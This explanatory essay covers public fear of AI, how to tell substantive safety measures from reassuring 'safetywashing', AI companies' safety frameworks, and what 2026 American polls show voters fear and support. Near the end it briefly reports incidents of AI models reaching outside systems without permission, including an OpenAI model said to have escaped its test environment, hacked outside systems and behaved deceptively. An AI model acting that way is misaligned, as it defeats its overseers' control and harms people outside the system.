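# Public fear of AI and the difference between real and reassuring safety measures

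## What a reassuring safety measure is

AI companies and the governments that oversee them respond to public worry with safety measures. A safety measure is any promise, rule, test, team, audit or release decision that its maker presents as lowering a risk from AI. A measure is reassuring when it lowers public worry, whether or not it also lowers the risk. A measure is substantive when it changes what its maker does in a way that lowers the stated risk. People outside a company mostly see the announcement, and they feel reassured long before they can learn anything about the risk.

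In *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) pointed out that "security" refers to both a feeling and a fact, and that a person can have either without the other. Anyone who wants people to feel secure can protect them and hope they notice, or comfort them without protecting them and hope they don't notice. Schneier argued that people do notice the difference if they have enough good and bad outcomes to compare and emotion does not cloud their judgment too much. A town can judge a new burglar alarm by its crime rate, but people cannot judge a national antiterrorism system by the number of attacks if there were none before or after it was introduced. The gravest risks from AI present a similar problem, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to judge a measure against and the subject frightens people.

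Felt safety and actual safety combine in four ways. Take an imaginary developer whose new models might help someone make a biological weapon.

| | The risk falls | The risk does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **People feel safer** | The developer tests each model, repairs what it finds and publishes results that people trust. | The developer announces the tests, then releases every model whatever the results. |
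| **People do not feel safer** | The developer finds and repairs the flaw before release, and nobody outside hears of it. | The developer drops the tests, the press reports it, and the worry stays. |

Schneier coined "security theater" for measures that comfort people without protecting them, such as a developer announcing tests and then ignoring them. The examples in *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) include guards who check visitors' photo ID at an office building, and the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after September 11 with unloaded guns. Schneier argues that politicians drift towards such measures because voters hardly see the defences that work best against terrorism, which are intelligence, investigation and emergency response, so these win few votes. A developer that quietly repairs its model likewise gets little credit because the public hardly sees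 the work.

Security theatre can be worthwhile. Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, described a maternity ward that put radio tags on babies' ankles to prevent abduction. Abductors took about 233 infants in the United States over 22 years, against some four million births a year, so a baby's chance of abduction was around 1 in 375,000. The tags mainly calmed mothers whose fear was much larger than the danger, and Schneier thought that was a fair use of a cheap device. But this defence depends on knowing the abduction rate. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, reported an objection from the audience at one of Schneier's talks that if the danger later grows, people will still feel reassured and underestimate it. For AI, the objection seems stronger than the defence, since nobody has a figure equivalent to the abduction rate and developers keep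 releasing more capable models.

### From greenwashing to safetywashing

The vocabulary for this in AI comes from "greenwashing", which means misleading people about how much a product or practice helps the environment. According to *What Is Greenwashing?*, a guide from the American environmental group NRDC, Jay Westerveld coined the word in 1986 after visiting a hotel in Fiji. The hotel asked guests to help the planet by reusing their towels, which also saved the hotel money.

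Around 2018, critics of the technology industry began to adapt the word. Obradovich, Powers and colleagues, in *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, wrote that some technology firms' publicity gave an impression of change that nobody could verify. Google had just published seven AI principles, Microsoft had published a book on "human-centered" AI, and the software company SAP had an ethics panel that included a theologian. "Ethics washing" was the term that lasted. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, took it from a talk that Chris Marsden gave in May of that year and argued that ethics had become the easy option for policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate. Wagner also proposed minimum criteria for a serious commitment, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law. *Competing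 Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, still uses the term in much the same sense, for cases in which ethics helps a firm's reputation but does not bind its decisions.

The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI gave critics a concrete case. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the expert group that wrote them, said companies had created an "industry" of ethics washing to delay regulation, Times Higher Education reported. According to Ursula Pachl, who took part in the group's discussions and is quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association for large technology companies, had the term "red lines" removed from the text. A section on long-term risks was also removed. Digitaleurope's head declined to comment on the red lines. Yet in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result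 both a compromise he was not proud of and the best text in the world on the subject. Critics can also go too far, and *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) uses the term "ethics bashing" for dismissing ethical work wholesale because companies misuse it.

"AI washing" usually means overselling how much AI a product contains, not how safe it is. But *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) includes a subtype that does count as a reassuring safety measure, "trustwashing", in which a company publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it.

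*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) uses its title word for presenting projects as friendlier to AI alignment than they are. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It was attracting money and attention, and Adam Scholl expected safetywashing to become more common. His example was a company that planned to train AI to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". He hoped that a handy word would make the behaviour easier to spot. The word was not entirely new, as one commenter remembered hearing it often among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

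Lizka Vaintrob's essay *Beware safety-washing* followed in January 2023 with a definition. To safety-wash, for Vaintrob, is to mislead people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety ranks high among a company's priorities, when that is false. The second half matters because a company can mislead people about itself without making any false claim about a product. Vaintrob listed some ways to do it:

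- choosing whichever approach to safety suits the company and concentrating on that;
- using the word "safety" for other qualities that the public might like in an AI, such as being unbiased or inoffensive;
- setting up a safety team and showing it to journalists while giving it little power;
- encouraging the idea that people who worry about AI safety are crazy.

Vaintrob conceded that some reassuring safety measures might be better than nothing, but she described two ways they do harm. They give people a false sense of security, which leaves them less prepared. They also weaken incentives, because a company that can win approval with a safety label has less reason to pay for the safety work the label describes.

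### What companies do in the name of safety

The companies at issue are mostly frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they run model evaluations. Some test what the model can do (help break into a computer network, for instance), and others test what it tends to do, like the MASK benchmark, which measures how often a model lies.

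An evaluation protects people only if someone acts on the result. AI companies set out how they will act in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google its Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks differ in rigour but share a structure, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on tracking by the watchdog group The Midas Project. Each company sets the thresholds, measures its own models against them and decides how to respond to the results.

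These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, which companies can break or withdraw without legal penalty. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would follow their frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, but as Gallagher notes, both laws leave the contents to the companies.

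An external audit is an examination by people outside the company who have access to evidence the public cannot see. Without that access, an outside assessment is informed commentary. The Future of Life Institute's report card on nine companies is therefore not an audit, however careful the graders were, because they relied largely on public documents, plus a survey that only five of the companies completed. Audits and outside tests have become the industry's preferred answer to its critics. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body in September 2026 that would test advanced models before release.

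### Two ways a measure can be hollow

Sociologists described hollow measures in organisations long before AI companies had any. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations have the same departments, programmes and procedures because society comes to regard these structures as proper. The structures often have little to do with the daily work, but adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with it. When an expected structure would get in the way of the work, the organisation can "decouple" the two by keeping the structure on display, working as before, and keeping inspection light so that nobody has to notice. Meyer and Rowan remarked that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

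Decoupling in this sense produces a policy-practice gap, in which an organisation announces a measure and does not carry it out. Gallagher gives an AI example. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, even though the model scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

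A company can also do everything it promised and leave the risk unchanged. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this a gap between means and ends and argued that it had become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. They reasoned that growing pressure to be accountable and transparent makes it harder for organisations to announce a policy and ignore it. Organisations therefore do what they announced, even in fields where it is unclear whether the activity produces the intended result. They then build increasingly elaborate internal structures to monitor the activity, reform those structures endlessly, and often divert resources from their core goals.

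Gallagher's account of Anthropic describes such a measure. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In Gallagher's reading, the compliance document is much thinner, defining tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, but would learn very little about the danger. This is a critic's reading, and Anthropic kept its more detailed voluntary policy, so the company may well do more than the compliance document requires, but a clean audit against that document could not establish that it does.

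An outsider can check whether a company kept a safety promise by comparing the promise with the record of what the company did. It is harder to judge whether the promised measure does any good, because that takes some understanding of how the harm would come about, and experts disagree about how AI would cause harm.

### Motive and effect

Neither gap proves bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some did it on purpose, while in others no one planned it.

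A selfish motive also doesn't prove that a measure is empty. Scholl made this point about the hotel towel signs. He guessed that they do the environment a little good on balance, though hotels would probably care less about water if it cost less. Likewise, a developer's tests can be strict even if it adopted them because it fears a scandal.

Arguments about AI companies often conflate whether executives are sincere with whether their proposals would work. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called its remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argued that the companies' warnings are not a scheme to raise their share prices, partly because their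 leaders had issued the same warnings before they had companies. Both could be right, because Alexander's evidence concerns the executives' sincerity and leaves open whether their proposals would work.

Outsiders can rarely settle what a company's motives are. They can get further with four checks on the measure itself:

1. **What does the promise oblige its maker to do?** A vague promise leaves nothing to verify.
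2. **Did its maker carry it out?** This looks for a policy-practice gap.
3. **Does the measure lower the risk?** This looks for a means-ends gap, and it has to face the objection that nobody agrees on what safe AI development is, a word whose meaning the companies themselves help to set, as De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, argue.
4. **Did the measure cost its maker anything?** Cost does not lower a risk, but it can be a signal of seriousness when a careless company would find the same act too expensive to copy.

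## Finding out what the public fears and what it supports

A measure can reassure people only about something that already worries them. So before putting a measure through the four checks, it helps to find out what the public fears and what response it would accept. The main evidence is opinion polls, and American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in 2026. Their figures are easy to misuse. Using the same June survey, one campaigner could report that 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI, and another could report that 66% chose something milder.

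The figures are easier to understand in this order: what people fear, how strongly they fear it, whom they trust, which measure they choose when the pollster states the alternative, and whether they vote on the issue. Most headlines cover only what people fear.

### What people fear

The best place to start is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out on 30 September, after public warnings about rogue AI agents. It found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very, 35% somewhat), while 25% were not. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

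Two other polls that month found similar alarm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Politico's pollsters asked 2,064 adults to rate the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate.

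The 52–33 split matters when judging a safety measure. Testing whether a model deceives its operators is relevant to the fear of autonomous agents, but it does little to stop a criminal from using a model that follows instructions. A company could address the smaller fear thoroughly and quote the 73% while doing nothing about the larger one.

Many people also worry about jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect the workforce. But people expect the damage to fall mostly on others. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American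 jobs over ten years. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27% of workers feared technology would make their own job obsolete, though that was seven points more than a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found a higher figure, 41% of employed people, when it asked about losing a job or having hours cut because of AI.

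### How strongly they fear it

People who say they are "concerned" about an event might think it likely, think it would be terrible if it happened, or lie awake over it. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) tried to separate these meanings in an online poll of 2,444 American adults, shortly after a YouGov poll found that 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, 72% answered only a little or not at all. 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for within fifty years. Asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

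Those figures are three years old and may well be too low now. But there are probably still more people who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI than who worry about it day to day.

The answer options also affect how pessimistic the public appears. Quinnipiac gave people two choices about AI in their day-to-day lives, and 53% expected more harm than good while 34% expected more good. Gallup asked about AI's effects in general and added a third choice, equal amounts of harm and good. That option drew 52%, while 39% expected more harm and 9% expected more good. The two questions differ in other ways, but the middle option must explain a good part of the gap, since the shares expecting more harm and more good were both smaller. The description of AI may also matter. In early 2023, Monmouth University told people that AI meant computers that can think for themselves, and 9% expected more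 good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities used a different description and more answer options, and 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities was not sure why the results were so far apart.

Public concern about AI has changed less than the September headlines suggest. In Gallup's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, and is now back to 39%. In June, 52% of people told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 50% a year earlier. Quinnipiac's figure on day-to-day harm hardly moved between March and the end of September, even though the warnings about rogue agents came in between.

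Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew, 2025) reports that in the median country of the 25 surveyed, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of adults in the United States and Italy and only 16% in South Korea. So a measure that calms Americans may address a worry that is much weaker elsewhere, and American polls are a poor guide to what South Korean voters would support.

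### Whom they trust

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), and only 3% trusted them a lot. Trust in businesses that use AI is not much higher. In Gallup's polling, 27% of Americans said they trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

Many people apparently distrust AI executives but still think their warnings about the danger are sincere. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

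About four in ten Americans trust neither political party on AI, and 67% disapprove of President Trump's handling of it, Ortutay and Sanders reported. In July, 51% told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party's AI policies. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on the issue, but this means little when so many people favour neither party.

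Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported little agreement among voters about who should be in charge of AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found a clearer pattern when it asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and companies came fourth. Backing from an outside body should therefore make a safety measure more politically credible than another promise from the company would.

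### Which measure they choose when the alternative is stated

Nearly everyone supports safety in the abstract, but a lawmaker can learn almost nothing from that. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, but the question included no specific guardrail or drawback. Another question did include a drawback, and 86% still supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. That is better evidence, although the drawback falls on the companies rather than the person answering. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters about a drawback for the country, and Balara reported that eight in ten preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China.

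When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In the Politico poll, however, 48% wanted to pause because AI is already "good enough", while 31% wanted to continue for the benefits. That poll did not offer slowing down as an option, so some people who would have preferred it probably chose the pause.

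The clearest demonstration is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It deserves some caution because the institute takes a side in the argument, though it describes its research as independent. Its *New Polling* (2026) came with a call for AI legislation "now" from the head of government affairs at the AI Policy Network. Still, the institute published the full wording of the survey and put related choices to voters several times with different alternatives, which makes it unusually good for seeing how the alternatives affect voters' answers.

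Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred the standards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. The ban would last until research proved the systems safe. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, voters preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. These results are consistent with a public that mostly likes standards best, would settle for a ban, and dislikes having no rules. The 63% doesn't show that most voters want a ban, because two-thirds preferred standards when those were an option.

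Put side by side, the results for stopping, pausing or banning cover a huge range:

| Poll | What people could choose | Share for stopping, pausing or banning |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including slowing down | 30% |
| Politico poll in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Pausing or continuing | 48% |
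| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Supporting an immediate pause until safety is proven, or not | Just under two-thirds |

Some of that range comes from different samples and dates, but the institute's own two figures come from one survey and are 42 points apart. The survey's margin of error is 4.2 points, which accounts for chance in who was sampled but not for the effect of the wording on the answers.

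The results for data centres were similar. When the choice was between banning a local data centre and accepting one with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38% when the data centre's AI systems would be subject to safeguards, and 47% accepted the data centre. The safeguards included safety and security standards, transparency rules and help for workers who need retraining. In other polls that simply asked about local data centres, opposition was 49% (Annenberg) and 72% (reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

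The 19-point fall is good news for supporters of regulation, and the institute presents it that way. It also shows how much a description of safeguards can reassure voters, even when nobody tells them who would enforce the safeguards or whether they would work. That gives a company that wants permission to build a strong reason to publish a list of safeguards, whatever is in it.

### The off switch and other easy questions

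The most popular idea in the institute's survey was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, which 86% supported. The question did not specify a mechanism. The institute explains that researchers use the term for at least three kinds of control: restricting access to specialised AI chips, cutting off or limiting a model already in use, and cutting the power or network connection to a data centre. These would cost different people very different amounts. A company that can already cut the power to its own data centres might claim to have met the demand without doing anything new.

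The off-switch question also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to inflate support. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and this one mentioned no drawback. The institute's three agree-disagree items drew 82% to 86% support, compared with 62% to 78% for its five forced choices on oversight and 59% to 71% for its three questions about supporting or opposing a single proposal. The items covered different topics, so the format can't explain the whole difference. But the format is a reason to trust the 86% support for an off switch less than the finding that 65% preferred required government review and 22% preferred voluntary review.

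In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 64.4% of respondents endorsed the fear that AI will make it too hard to tell what is human, and 65.9% endorsed the hope that it will let humanity push past its current limits. A person can sensibly hold both views, but reporting only one of these figures would badly distort the picture of public opinion. Respondents did not agree with every statement, since only 39.7% thought that AI in science would give people a control over nature that they shouldn't have.

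Sponsors can tilt a question further. A survey by the advocacy group Demand Progress, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways and gave biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples; 63% said yes. It then asked whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release, so respondents had just been thinking about those dangers when they answered. Sponsors also choose which polls to cite. A memo from the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) gathers favourable results from several pollsters, including one from August 2023, under headings such as one reporting a 6–1 rejection of industry self-regulation.

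None of this justifies dismissing a campaigner's poll. Sponsorship is a motive, but a poll, like a safety measure, should be judged by what its sponsor did. Quinnipiac, which has no such campaign, found 86% support for independent standards, higher than any figure the AI Policy Institute got for standards.

Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. The institute used an opt-in panel of people who had signed up to take surveys online, while the AP-NORC poll drew its sample at random from a panel designed to represent the whole population. Weighting can correct an opt-in sample for age or education, but not for whatever else makes people sign up. The two polls differ on who is most worried. In the institute's survey, 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Ortutay and Sanders reported more concern about the speed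 of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Gallup also found young people more pessimistic than average. The questions differed, and likely voters are a different group from all adults, but a strategist would be unwise to build a campaign around older voters based on the opt-in figure alone.

Some people have no opinion on a policy until a pollster asks for one. Few have thought about whether the federal government should review AI models before release, but most will answer anyway. Rethink Priorities worried that polls on AI were collecting such "pseudo-opinions". When it described the 2023 proposal to pause AI research more neutrally than YouGov had, noting that some technology leaders disagreed, support was 51% instead of 58% to 61%. The drop was modest, and supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one. Views on the general direction of policy seem fairly firm, but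 people may change their minds about a particular measure once they hear a good argument against it. Researchers can test this directly with message experiments.

### Where the parties differ

Liberals and conservatives have become more divided in their fear of extinction from AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. On policy, however, the AI Policy Institute found very small gaps between the parties. An off switch was supported by 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, mandatory standards were preferred to no regulation by 82% and 77%, and a formal review before release was supported by 64% and 66%.

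So Republicans support many of the same measures even though, judging by conservatives, they have not become more afraid of AI. They were more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72% to 61%) and national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%), which suggests that some of them are more concerned about China than about rogue AI.

Party differences look small when people are asked about controlling AI in general, and larger when they are asked about its pace or the government's record. In the Politico poll, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 backed a pause, against 44% of Trump voters. About three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. With a Republican in the White House,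 Republicans answering that question were partly judging their own side's work. Annenberg still found AI regulation the least polarised of the eight issues on which it asked people to compare Harris with Trump, though the parties stood 65 points apart on whether Harris would have done better.

### Whether they vote on it

AI ranks low on salience, the weight an issue carries when people vote or politicians set priorities. On the day of the November 2026 midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading issues, and *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) also put the economy first. An AP-NORC survey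 that asked about AI alongside these issues found it well behind the economy and living costs, EconoTimes reported.

Campaigners' figures are weaker evidence that AI sways votes than they seem. Public Citizen's memo cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. But the poll question, unlike a ballot paper, mentioned AI and gave voters a reason to care about it. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue, but that prediction is little guide to how they themselves will vote.

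AI's low rank among voters' concerns may understate its political weight, because somebody who fears losing a job to AI, or who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill, may well tell a pollster that the top issue is the economy. Ortutay and Sanders noted that data centres had become prominent in several major races. If AI does decide votes, it will probably do so first through concerns about jobs and electricity bills, and a measure against extinction would not help a candidate much with those concerns.

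Lawmakers' beliefs about what voters care about also matter, and their staff put AI near the bottom. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters, and 93% included the cost of living, while 6% included AI or data centres. That figure for AI may have risen since the alarm in September. A lawmaker who believes that voters worry about AI but won't vote on it has good reason to be seen backing a safety measure, and little reason to find out whether it works.

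## Why alarm wins support for some measures and not others

Lawmakers who believe voters worry about AI but won't base their votes on it can still come under sudden pressure to act, as many members of Congress did in September 2026. By early December, Congress had three serious bills to consider but had passed none of them.

Fear turns into support for a particular measure in stages. The danger has to seem serious and real, and other people have to be talking about it. Then someone has to present a measure as the answer and get it through a legislature before public attention fades.

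### What makes a danger frightening

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated hazards for qualities such as newness, deadliness and controllability. The ratings fell into two groups. One, which Slovic called "dread", is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms. The other is how unknown the hazard is, which is high when it is new, hard to observe or slow to do its damage. Dread mattered more, and the higher a hazard scored on it, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts paid more attention to yearly deaths, so they ranked nuclear power 20th in risk among 30 activities and technologies, while members of the League of Women Voters ranked it first.

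An AI system that escapes its operators ought to score high on both. But most people know AI as a chatbot that they choose to open and can close, which makes it familiar and easy to control. How much someone dreads AI probably depends on whether they picture the escaped system or the chatbot.

Slovic's account is better at explaining which hazards a society fears than which people fear them. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Lennart Sjöberg argued that its impressive results came from averaging many people's ratings, and that it usually explains only around a fifth of the differences in perceived risk. Slovic's account also seems to predict that warning of extinction, the most dreadful outcome, would be the best way to rouse people about AI, but the evidence so far is against this.

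### Why extinction is a weak message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The aim was to find out which messages would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set, which kept people from rating everything as important. Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last, although existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

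This method only ranks messages against one another, so existential risk could come last and still worry people a good deal. Picking a message in an online survey is also not much like writing to Congress. The focus groups gave a reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. People cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The messages about children may therefore be more useful to a campaigner, and they also scored more consistently across wordings.

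Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer, since they argue openly for mobilising the public. They explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

Some critics of extinction warnings object instead that they distract from harms AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with three preregistered experiments and 10,800 participants. People read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate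 harms, which still concerned them more. This is by far the largest of the experiments, and it is good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another. Time on the Senate floor is more limited, though, and an experiment on people reading headlines can't show whether extinction crowds out other harms there.

A longer argument can move people further than a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, followed by a moderated conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies went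 largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The average rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The 15 people who knew only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The audience was small and unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. The survey also didn't ask about any policy, so it shows that an argument can raise fear among interested people, but not what they would then support.

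Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of tests, held in late July and mid-August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script to show which lines they like. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

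Between the rounds, more details came out about an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, hacked outside systems and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives with that story. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect. It gave people who had dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering a real case to think about.

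This is the most interesting result of the group and the least well documented. The summary gives no sample size and names no client. The second script also differed in other ways, for instance by including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that extinction did so badly in the earlier message test because listeners felt dread but didn't believe the story. A real incident makes the danger more believable than another worried executive can, especially to people who don't trust executives.

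In the first round, however, participants supported the six policies Engagious described whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If this holds more widely, campaigners may be putting a lot of effort into making people fear extinction when those people would have backed the rules anyway.

### How the alarm spread in 2026

Over the summer, the public learned of several incidents in which AI models had reached outside systems without permission. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) described a surge of public attention and reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. *AI panic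 sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) counted several new bipartisan efforts to regulate AI in the week after current and former employees of the two companies spoke out.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call alarm that feeds on itself an "availability cascade" (*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, 1999). They build on the finding that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example. Each person who voices a fear makes it easier for others to recall, and so more believable. The alarm also spreads because people without the knowledge to judge for themselves rely on what others seem to believe, and people who privately disagree keep quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish. Activists who understand the process can set it off deliberately.

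Both pressures were probably at work in September. Very few people can check an estimate like Hubinger's, and a lawmaker who had nothing to say about AI that week would have looked out of touch. Republicans also felt pressure in the opposite direction, because President Trump posted on 14 September that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX".

A cascade looks the same from outside whether the danger is real or imaginary, which is a problem for the theory. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Coxon and Hubinger also had direct knowledge of the companies' work, which people in a pure cascade lack. Polls before and after the warnings showed that the public's level of worry hardly changed, but journalists and politicians talked much more about a worry that most people already had.

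In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein argued that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He cited an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which a typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. The shock frightened people so much that making it 99 times as likely raised the amount they would pay by less than half.

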